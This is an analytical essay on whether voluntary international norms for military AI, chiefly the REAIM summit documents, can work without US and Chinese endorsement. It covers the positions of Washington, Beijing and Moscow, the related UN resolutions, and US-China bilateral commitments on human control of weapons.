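# Can international military AI norms succeed without US and Chinese endorsement?

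## The REAIM summits and why the great powers stayed out of the 2026 document

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits about how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, which brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis on a law and policy site, lists summits in The Hague (February 2023), Seoul (September 2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026), with a fourth to be hosted by Kenya in Nairobi in April 2027. Each summit has produced a short document of voluntary principles, which governments may endorse on the day or later. The United States and China both endorsed the first document. The United States endorsed the second but China did not, and neither has endorsed the third.

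The founders are middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but without the military reach of the United States, China or Russia. They are writing norms, or shared standards of proper conduct, for military AI, but the two countries that lead in the technology have not endorsed the 2026 document.

### What the documents cover and what endorsement means

Military AI is any use of AI by armed forces, not just in weapons. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the United States predicted that some of the largest effects would be in maintenance, logistics, training, intelligence and decision support. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, include even payroll and promotion systems. An autonomous weapon system is a much narrower category, covering weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets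 without further human action. States still dispute the exact wording. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that also identify the target themselves, while most other states think "select" already includes that step.

US forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets during the airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Such software is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides on each attack. Before 2023, diplomats mostly discussed autonomous weapons, chiefly in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Dutch government set up REAIM partly to bring the rest of military AI into the discussion.

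Endorsing a REAIM document creates no legal duty. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop a similar US-led text, and Jenks, a US Army legal adviser, write that endorsing that text neither changes a state's existing obligations under international law nor adds new ones. The law of war applies to a missile that uses AI whether or not the government firing it has endorsed a document. An endorsing government makes a public political commitment, which its parliament, its allies or the press can later compare with its behaviour. None of the three REAIM documents requires reporting, sets a deadline or provides for inspections.

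So it is not obvious what it would mean for such a document to succeed. There are at least three possibilities:

- Policy uptake: a state writes the norm into its own doctrine, purchasing rules or law.
- Change among endorsers: the armed forces of a state that endorsed the norm act differently because of it.
- Change among non-endorsers: the armed forces of a state that stayed out act differently because of it.

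The 2026 document recommends that militaries keep audit trails for their AI systems. A defence ministry can put a logging requirement into its contracts, and anyone can check that it has done so. It is much harder to find out whether units in combat keep the logs, and whether investigators open them after a strike has killed civilians. It is harder still to show that the United States or China began to log more because other countries did. Changes at any of these levels may also have causes other than REAIM. The Pentagon adopted its first AI strategy in 2018, five years before the first summit, so a responsible-AI policy is not by itself evidence that REAIM achieved anything.

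### Three summits, three documents

The documents stay open for endorsement, so any count needs a date.

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China | Human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague) | "more than 60" on 16 February 2023; 57 in a March 2023 account | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul) | 61 on 12 September 2024 | Yes | No | Explicit clause |
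| Pathways to Action (A Coruña) | 35 on 5 February 2026; 40 on 26 February; 45 in early July | No | No | Not mentioned |

Sources differ on how many governments endorsed the Call to Action at The Hague. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), gave the higher figure in his closing remarks, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put it at 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Support was broad on either count, and the text was easy to endorse because a military could accept it without changing any of its programmes. In its 25 points, the governments at REAIM (2023) promised to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions, stressed human oversight and training, and invited one another to write national frameworks.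 They also acknowledged that adopting AI too slowly could leave a military at a disadvantage. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* quoted no dissenting government, but it reported experts' objection that the statement left out AI-guided drones and weapons that could kill with no human intervention.

The organisers tried to go further in Seoul. Representatives of more than 90 states came to the ministerial meeting, and 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) lists applications that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons and decision support in combat, and sets out the principle that people must keep appropriate "judgement and control over the use of force". About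 30 governments that had sent representatives did not sign. "We will never have the whole world on board," the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute warned in the same report that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off.

The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. On its last day only 35 of the 85 states present, or 41 percent, endorsed the resulting document, compared with roughly two thirds in Seoul. Three weeks later the count was 40, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. By early July the running list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 names. That is still fewer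 than in Seoul, but they include France, Britain and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which is fighting a war with AI-enabled drones.

The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) is the most practical of the three texts. Its 28 paragraphs invite states to train operators before a system enters service, test it for a defined use, conduct legal reviews, record incidents, and name a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also proposes that states share information on national oversight and consider crisis-communication arrangements. Much of this is hedged with phrases like "where appropriate". Still, an outsider could ask a ministry whether it has a focal point and get a yes or no answer, which the Call to Action doesn't allow.

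The language on human control, by contrast, became weaker. The Blueprint called for people to stay in control of, and involved in, every step "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" plausibly extends the clause beyond the launch order to the warning and intelligence systems on which a leader would rely. The Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons. Its broader language is also softer. It says AI decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, with the degree of human involvement depending on context, and it drops the phrase about control over the use of force.

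RSIS finds the omission of the nuclear clause unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. It cites a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state supported. This inference about motives fits the record only in part. The United States, France and Britain all endorsed the Blueprint, which contained the clause. In 2022 they had also submitted a paper on responsible nuclear practices, which SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) lists among the initiatives touching on AI in nuclear forces. The reluctance RSIS describes seems to better explain why states ignored a proposal by an expert commission, GC REAIM, for a legally binding rule on the subject than why they dropped a voluntary clause that several of them had already accepted.

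### China: what Beijing said and what others infer

China's general position has stayed the same even though its endorsements have changed. At The Hague it endorsed the Call to Action and recommended working through the UN. It sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse that summit's document. Asked about the summit the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles (prudence, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism) and promised to remain "open and constructive" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*). Fox News (2024) noted that she gave no reason for staying out.

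The Chinese account of A Coruña is similar. In the official readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, delegation head Li Chijiang said that weapon systems must always remain under human control. He wanted the UN to play "its due role" and rules to rest on "broad consensus". A month later, a defence ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) repeated the demand for human control and UN-centred governance, and criticised American military use of AI. In these statements, China asks for more human control than the Pathways contain, but the readout does not explain why China would not endorse them.

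According to Geopolitechs's summary, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang argues that China stayed out because it finds "responsible use" too vague, fears that the framework would lock in Western technological dominance, and wants room to develop its own systems while it catches up. Jin also argues that restraint in secret programmes is hard to verify, so China and the United States each worry that the other will cheat. These motives are plausible, but they are a journalist's interpretation rather than a statement of policy.

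Three passages in the Blueprint could have troubled Beijing: the nuclear clause, a favourable mention of the US-led declaration, and a call for "robust control and security measures" to keep military AI from irresponsible actors, which a government facing US export controls might read with suspicion. Mao complained of none of them, and China declined to endorse the Pathways even though it omits all three. A dislike of the word "responsible" cannot be the whole explanation either, since the word appears throughout the document China endorsed in 2023. The motive best supported by China's conduct is a preference for the UN. Just Security reports that China voted for the 2025 UN resolution on military AI and backed a new UN process at talks in June 2026. But China already had that preference in 2023. By 2026 the text had become more concrete and the United States no longer endorsed it, so Beijing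 had very little to lose by staying out. That last point is conjecture, but it matters for anyone who hopes to bring China back by redrafting.

### The United States: from sponsor to absentee

On 16 February 2023, the day the first REAIM summit closed, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states" to join in implementing international norms, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). The November 2023 version has ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It has no nuclear clause. Endorsers also undertook to implement the measures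 and publish appropriate information about their implementation, a firmer commitment than any in the REAIM texts. Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023 and 58 by March 2025.

In September 2024 the United States also endorsed the Blueprint. The Trump administration's 2025 submission to the UN still presented the Declaration as a useful forum. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote about the Declaration's training and assistance work in the past tense in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. In July, Just Security reported that Washington had suspended its work on the Declaration.

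The United States objects to international rules on grounds of both sovereignty and substance. Explaining its 2025 vote against the UN resolution on military AI, the government said that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It saw the resolution as a first step towards centralised control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters", and called deciding the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". In its 2025 submission, it argued that the law of war already governs AI, as it does every other means of fighting, and that a weapon is not suspect merely because it is new. It also argued that loose standards such as "meaningful human control" could outlaw functions that militaries have used for decades and hold back precision that spares civilians. It described existing US policy as the "gold standard".

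This argument is coherent against a UN regime but weaker against the Pathways, because REAIM is not a UN body and the same United States' *Explanation of vote* ends its passage on AI by welcoming "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The content should not have been hard to accept either, since the testing, training, legal reviews and documentation in the Pathways closely resemble measures that American officials had drafted and promoted. Paragraph 3 might have been awkward, because it takes note of the UN resolution that Washington had just opposed. But no American statement connects the sovereignty argument to the refusal at A Coruña, and Just Security observes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role. The most likely explanation is that Washington is withdrawing from joint statements on AI in general, rather than objecting to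 this one in particular. Jin's alternative explanation is that Washington wants to protect its lead and write rules only with allies. The second part fits the record poorly, since Washington invited all states to join the Political Declaration and has since suspended its work even on that.

The American turn also affected other governments. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and doubts about the relationship's future, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) does not name the countries. RSIS mentions the alarm in those weeks over a possible American annexation of Greenland. In Horowitz and Kahn's account, a government unsure of its standing with Washington will think twice before signing principles that Washington might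 oppose. If they are right, a great power can reduce support for a norm without arguing against it.

Waldersee also reported a rival explanation. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Brekelmans spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would like everyone to accept limits but fears being the only one to keep them. Both explanations are probably true of some states. Better relations with Washington would remove the first obstacle, but discomfort with concrete policies would grow with every attempt to make the norms more specific.

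### Russia: never invited, and opposed

Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it to the summits in The Hague or Seoul, and Just Security describes the series as open to every state but Russia. So Russia's absence from the list of endorsers, unlike that of China or the United States, does not reflect a decision about any of the documents.

In a working paper for the June 2026 talks in Geneva, the Russian Federation (2026) called summits like REAIM "of destructive nature". It objected that a narrow circle of states agrees on standards and then presents them to everyone else as "ready-made solutions", displacing negotiation between all governments. It also argued that "responsible" is not a category of international law, and that nobody has settled who decides whether a state's use of AI qualifies. In Russia's view, the leading countries would use the label to hold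 back the rest while keeping their own freedom of action. This reasoning overlaps a good deal with the motives Jin attributes to China.

The procedural complaint has some merit. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, and RSIS describes these as a way to bring ideas from the summits to a wider group of states. But submitting a proposal to a body where every state has a vote is not the same as imposing it, and the summits' documents are not binding. Russia would probably not have given its endorsement even if it had been invited. In the same paper, it calls talks on restrictions premature, rejects the use of human rights law in the debate, and considers terms like "explainability" and "traceability" inappropriate, although both are common in the REAIM texts. It also wants any dialogue to proceed by consensus, which would let any single state, including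 Russia, block the outcome.

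## The case for middle powers going ahead with voluntary norms

The Netherlands and South Korea have kept writing norms for military AI without waiting for the United States, China or Russia. They explained their reasoning in November 2025 to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out a national approach. The Netherlands therefore wanted to go "step by step" and did not presume "a fixed endpoint". The South Korean delegate called on states to unite around principles for responsible use and thought keeping up the momentum was crucial.

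Speed is the most obvious attraction. A voluntary text needs no ratification and no agreed legal definitions, and a government that dislikes it can stay out but cannot block it. REAIM produced three documents in three years. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons has been working since 2017, and Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 its members still disagreed about which weapons their discussions covered.

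Breadth may matter more. Software that recommends a target to an officer falls outside the CCW group's mandate, but REAIM covers it.

The summits also bring in the companies that build these systems. A supplier chooses the training data, runs many tests and ships the updates, often long before an officer sees the product. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) reports that non-governmental participants led some sessions alongside states in The Hague and Seoul. At A Coruña, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for industry, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators (UNIDIR, 2026). Russia, by contrast, objected in 2025 to language in the UN resolution that gave companies and civil society a part in the discussion.

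For countries without a large AI programme, the main benefit is probably help with national policy. Before the Seoul summit, the two founders held regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online, where military officers, lawyers and engineers met policymakers. A defence ministry about to buy its first AI system can get a list of what to test and whom to put in charge from such meetings instead of writing its own.

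A great power can rejoin voluntary norms at any time without renegotiating the text. The United States went from sponsoring them to not taking part after one change of government, and another change could reverse that. RSIS argues that REAIM began as a middle-power initiative and that middle powers can sustain it in the meantime. But the same openness also makes it easy to leave, and the United States stopped taking part without having to withdraw from anything.

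### GC REAIM's proposals and what survived in the Pathways

The founders also wanted expert advice on where the norms should go next. At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an independent body with a Dutch think tank as its secretariat. South Korea presented the commission's final report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025.

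RSIS summarises the report's three guiding principles. The first is that international law applies to military AI. The second is that militaries should design, develop and test AI systems in a structured way throughout the systems' lives. The third is that the people who build and use the systems need support to exercise "informed human agency", which roughly means understanding a system well enough to make a real decision with it. The Pathways to Action reflects all three principles but takes up only two of the commission's five recommendations.

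| GC REAIM recommendation | In the Pathways? |
|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Yes (paragraphs 8–10) |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Yes (paragraphs 12, 15 and 19–21) |
| Agree a binding rule on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Set up a permanent dialogue mechanism | No |
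| Create a central expert network to spread knowledge and build capacity | No |

A government can carry out either of the accepted recommendations on its own, but the other three would require states to jointly make binding commitments or fund something.

UN voting suggests that a binding nuclear rule had no chance. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. France and Britain, which both later endorsed the Pathways, voted against it.

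RSIS attributes states' wariness of the dialogue mechanism and the expert network to the cost of staffing and funding new platforms. Cost is probably part of the reason, but four months after A Coruña, most of the states that met in Geneva asked for a new UN forum on military AI, which would also cost money. Many governments seem to want a permanent dialogue outside REAIM.

### Taking the norms to the United Nations

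The Netherlands and South Korea had already begun to pursue such norms. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted their first resolution on military AI, 79/239. In *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions (United Nations figures). North Korea and Russia opposed it, and the United States voted in favour.

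Thirty-one member states sent in their views, compared with 73 states in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI, or less capacity to address it. In the report that followed, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states work towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

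The second resolution, 80/58, took a small step in that direction by scheduling three days of informal talks. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China voted in favour. The United States switched to opposing it, joining Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

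The First Committee's resolutions on military AI lost US support but not their majority, with votes in favour going from 165 in 2024 to 166 in 2025. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that a third resolution won 171 votes on 30 October 2026. Endorsements of the REAIM documents fell over the same period, probably because a vote for more discussion requires almost nothing of a defence ministry, while the Pathways calls for training, testing and incident records. The UN votes are therefore good evidence that governments want to talk about military AI, but weak evidence that they would accept particular norms.

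Moving to the UN does not remove the objections to REAIM either. In the 2025 debate, Russia's delegate called the resolution an attempt to promote "an exclusively Western approach". Belarus complained that it left key concepts undefined, and Iran's delegate saw the phrase "responsible application" as a way for a few countries to restrict everyone else. But all three could vote, which they could not do at A Coruña.

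The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, and in Klare's account participants agreed on little except that they should keep talking. Just Security reports, however, that most states wanted a new UN process, and that many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state may join. Several of them wanted to limit it to a narrow task, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. China supported a new process. Russia repeated its demand for consensus and wanted all the big powers to take part.

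Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join a working group, since either could then block a result it disliked. This would be a major concession for the middle powers, because REAIM's great advantage is that absent states have no veto, and a working group with a consensus rule would give them one. The United States might use a veto as it did earlier in 2026 at the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus. It opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies, and the commission could then meet only informally.

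The October 2026 resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which sounds like less than a working group. The sponsors had reason to be cautious, because many states wanted to see what the CCW's review conference would decide in November before committing to another set of meetings.

On 17 June, during the Geneva week, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a permanent institution for research, dialogue and training. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had funded it, including the United States, Russia and China (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). Funding a research centre commits a government to very little, but this one is continuing work on the industry guidelines launched at A Coruña. Three governments that have not endorsed the Pathways are therefore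 helping to pay for an institution that carries on some of REAIM's work. The centre also does part of what GC REAIM wanted from its expert network.

At the Geneva talks, Kenya announced the 2027 summit in Nairobi. In February, RSIS had thought it was unclear whether there would be a fourth summit, and had advised any future host to spend less effort on outcome documents and more on putting the existing ones into practice. Kenya is a sensible choice for that because it hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, and the summit could give African governments better access to the companies whose systems they may buy.

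### Have the declarations changed what armed forces do?

All of this is diplomatic activity, which does not show whether any military behaves differently. The published evidence on that is thin. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which UNIDIR released at A Coruña, collects existing national policies and includes figures on the assurance that states look for when they buy different kinds of military AI. It also covers incident response and crisis management.

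It is unclear whether REAIM had anything to do with this. UNIDIR credits the consultations with having "translated international debate into regional and national relevance", but its account of the summit gives no example of a contract, weapons review or policy that a government changed because of REAIM. Afina and Persi Paoli, who both work at UNIDIR, were more critical in May 2025. They wrote that everyone acknowledges military AI is technical, yet the specifics of why to regulate it and how to implement the rules are "consistently missing from the picture". UNIDIR has advised every REAIM host so far, so they have no obvious reason to belittle the process. Bruun and colleagues similarly concluded that many of the international conversations in 2025 were still about terminology and concerns rather than concrete measures.

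Any change that does turn up may also have other causes. NATO adopted its own principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, sixteen months before the first REAIM summit, and many of REAIM's European supporters belong to NATO. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons. A Dutch or Spanish ministry that now reviews an AI-enabled missile carefully may be following either of these rather than REAIM's norms.

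A fairer test would look at countries outside NATO that had no policy on military AI before attending a regional consultation. If several of them then adopted a policy in language close to the REAIM texts, and officials could say where the language came from, that would be decent evidence of policy uptake. Kenya and its neighbours would be a good place to start.

The lack of evidence counts more against some of the three documents than others. The Pathways is only ten months old, and defence procurement takes years. The Call to Action is nearly four years old, long enough to have left some trace in published doctrine. Weapons reviews are harder to judge because governments rarely publish them.

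Ukraine seems the obvious test of whether an endorsement restrains anyone. It endorsed the Pathways and co-sponsored resolution 80/58 while fighting a war in which drones are becoming steadily more autonomous. Ukrainian forces use drones with software that tracks a target and steers the last part of the flight after jamming has cut the operator's signal. A person normally still chooses the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapon systems in the usual sense, but the person's part in the attack ends earlier than it used to.

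There is no public sign that the endorsement has slowed any of this, but it does not seem to have required Ukraine to stop doing anything. The Pathways lets the degree of human involvement vary with context and sets no limit on autonomy, so Ukraine could hand much more of an attack to software without contradicting the text. A more useful study would examine whether Ukrainian forces keep the incident records that the text calls for, such as logs of cases in which a drone locks on to the wrong object, and whether anyone changes the software as a result.

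I think Ukraine could endorse the Pathways while fighting for its survival mainly because the document did not hinder its war effort.

The Netherlands and South Korea could fairly reply that a stricter text would have lost them the endorser with the most combat experience of AI-enabled drones, and that this country's records of what goes wrong would be more useful to other militaries than another signature.

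### What the cyber norms suggest about great-power endorsement

In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson questions whether agreements on military AI have any practical effect when the most powerful states openly sideline them. War rewards speed and technical advantage, while diplomacy is slow and depends on political consensus. Washington and Beijing regard AI dominance as central to their long-term power, and Pearson sees no sign that either would give up an advantage for the sake of precaution.

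This argument assumes that great-power endorsement would make a large difference. The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace allow a rough check, because the great powers endorsed them. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms. Under one, a state should not violate its obligations under international law by using cyber operations to intentionally damage critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

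On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia has denied involvement. In 2024 US agencies said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had gained access to American energy and water networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China also denied this. The second case is a less clear breach than the first, because gaining access is not the same as causing damage.

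Great-power endorsement of the cyber norms, then, did not secure compliance. Even if Washington and Beijing had endorsed the Pathways, their forces might still not have followed the text. But this is limited comfort for the middle powers, because if states can break norms they accepted, they have even less reason to observe norms they declined. The record also cannot show that the cyber norms had no effect, since nobody can observe what states would have done without them.

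Endorsement helped keep the cyber talks going. A UN working group held 11 sessions between 2021 and 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus, its chair told the First Committee (UN Transcripts). States also agreed on a permanent successor to the group. Belarus, which abstained on military AI, praised the result as proof that countries can still find common ground, but Iran's delegate said that after 25 years of such talks states still disagreed about how international law applies.

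The best reply to Pearson depends on what a norm requires. Testing a system properly and training its operators usually makes a force more effective, whether or not its rivals do the same. The "prisoner's dilemma" that the Dutch defence minister described therefore hardly arises, although a military in a hurry may still skip the tests. A rule that a person must approve every attack, however, may disadvantage a commander who expects to face a faster, less restricted opponent, and in that case the absence of the United States and China matters a great deal. Most norms in the Pathways are like testing and training in this respect, so middle powers can adopt them on their own. But the fears that Pearson and many others express about military AI are mostly about norms that could put those who follow them at a disadvantage.

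Middle powers might also influence non-endorsers through their suppliers. A company that builds audit logs into a product for the Dutch and South Korean ministries may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. The effect is likely to be modest because the Pentagon is a much bigger customer than either ministry, so suppliers have more reason to design for its requirements.

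## The case for starting with a US-Chinese agreement

Some experts want the United States and China to lead because limits on autonomy are hard to accept while a rival rejects them. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, argued at Tsinghua University that the two dominant AI powers should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Stokes (2025), of the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar case to Americans. He thinks the United States cannot be the prime mover in military AI, as it wants to be, unless it leads on the rules again.

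Neither of them dismisses rules written by other countries. The stronger claim, that rules matter only once the US and China accept them, depends on two premises. It is closer to Pearson's view of agreements that the most powerful states sideline.

One premise is that the United States and China hold most of the world's military AI capability. They lead in the technology, but how far ahead their armed forces are is harder to establish. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) estimates that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, but a world total does not show how much each country spent. The premise also holds better for some systems than for others. Ukraine fields increasingly autonomous drones, but few states could build the satellites, sensors and software needed to find targets across a theatre of war.

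The other premise is that promises by third parties won't lead either country to hold back. If the Netherlands promises to keep a person in charge of every attack, a Chinese planner learns nothing about what American forces would do in a war over Taiwan. Consistent with this, the Belfer Center quotes Xi Jinping calling for "complete self-reliance" in AI and Donald Trump promising to do "whatever it takes" to lead. But a government that wants to lead may still want its rival to accept a limit. Whether an outside norm can help depends largely on what each side would gain by cheating.

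### An illustration: when an outside norm can help

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to deploy a weapon that attacks without human approval. The invented numbers below show the payoff to one state, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Deploy | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If deploying alone has a payoff of 3, a state that is sure its rival will hold back should also hold back, because it would get 4 instead of 3. If it is sure its rival will deploy, it should deploy too, because it would get 2 instead of 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the rivals reach depends on whether they trust each other.

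Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average and deploying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better when p is above 2/3. Two states that each put the chance at 60 percent will both deploy, although both would prefer mutual restraint. A norm written by outsiders could help without imposing penalties. If it gave the rivals a clear shared limit and raised each one's estimate to 70 percent, both would hold back.

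If deploying alone is worth 5, deploying is worth 3p + 2 on average, which is always more than the 4p from holding back. Each state therefore does better by deploying whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. Even complete trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 1 by cheating.

A penalty of more than 1 for deploying alone would remove that gain. Verification could also work if a state that catches its rival cheating deploys in response, leaving the cheat with 2. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, cheating yields 5 − 3d on average. This is less than the 4 from complying when d is above 1/3, so inspectors would need to catch more than a third of violations to deter cheating.

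Military AI probably includes both kinds of problem. Letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons would gain a state little and might destroy it, so mutual restraint should be fairly stable. A drone swarm that can operate without a radio link could give a state an advantage in battle, so restraint there is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. This may be why the only specific limit on military AI that the United States and China have both put in writing concerns nuclear weapons.

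### The bilateral record

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and each government then published its own summary, in which the leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also agreed on the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. The summaries contained no definitions and no means of checking compliance, and neither leader signed an agreement.

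The sentence on nuclear weapons probably required little change from either side. CNAS (2022) had already observed that nuclear command systems in both countries still required a human decision. Shipboard defence systems, which might be used in a naval confrontation, did not require one.

Biden left office two months after Lima, and the two countries made no further joint commitments on AI until September 2026. In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China announced an AI dialogue without giving a date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

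Both governments put the dialogue in writing at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's list of outcomes, published in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses almost the same wording, with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither government mentioned weapons in these clauses. China added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but did not link it to AI.

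Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details of the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious AI incidents. Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether a military drone firing on the wrong ship would count as an incident.

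Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries three versions of the agreement, all from that interview:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
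- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The broadest of these rules would apply to a single drone choosing a single truck, while the narrowest would let a general order an offensive and leave the choice of every target to software. None specifies what the human has to do, and "involved" is a weaker word than "control".

No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reported that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that does not confirm any of Bessent's versions. The two leaders quite possibly did agree on something of this kind, since China has often called for human control of weapons. But anyone trying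 to hold them to it has only the Treasury secretary's description on television.

### What American and Chinese experts propose

Stokes wants Trump and Xi to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and having officials work out implementation and verification. He notes that France and Britain have already issued similar statements. Those officials would have to decide, for example, whether human control extends to early-warning software. Guerra (2025) recommends writing the human role in nuclear decisions into US federal law. Congress could do this without waiting for China, and the law would outlast the president who signed it, but Beijing would still have to trust that the US was complying.

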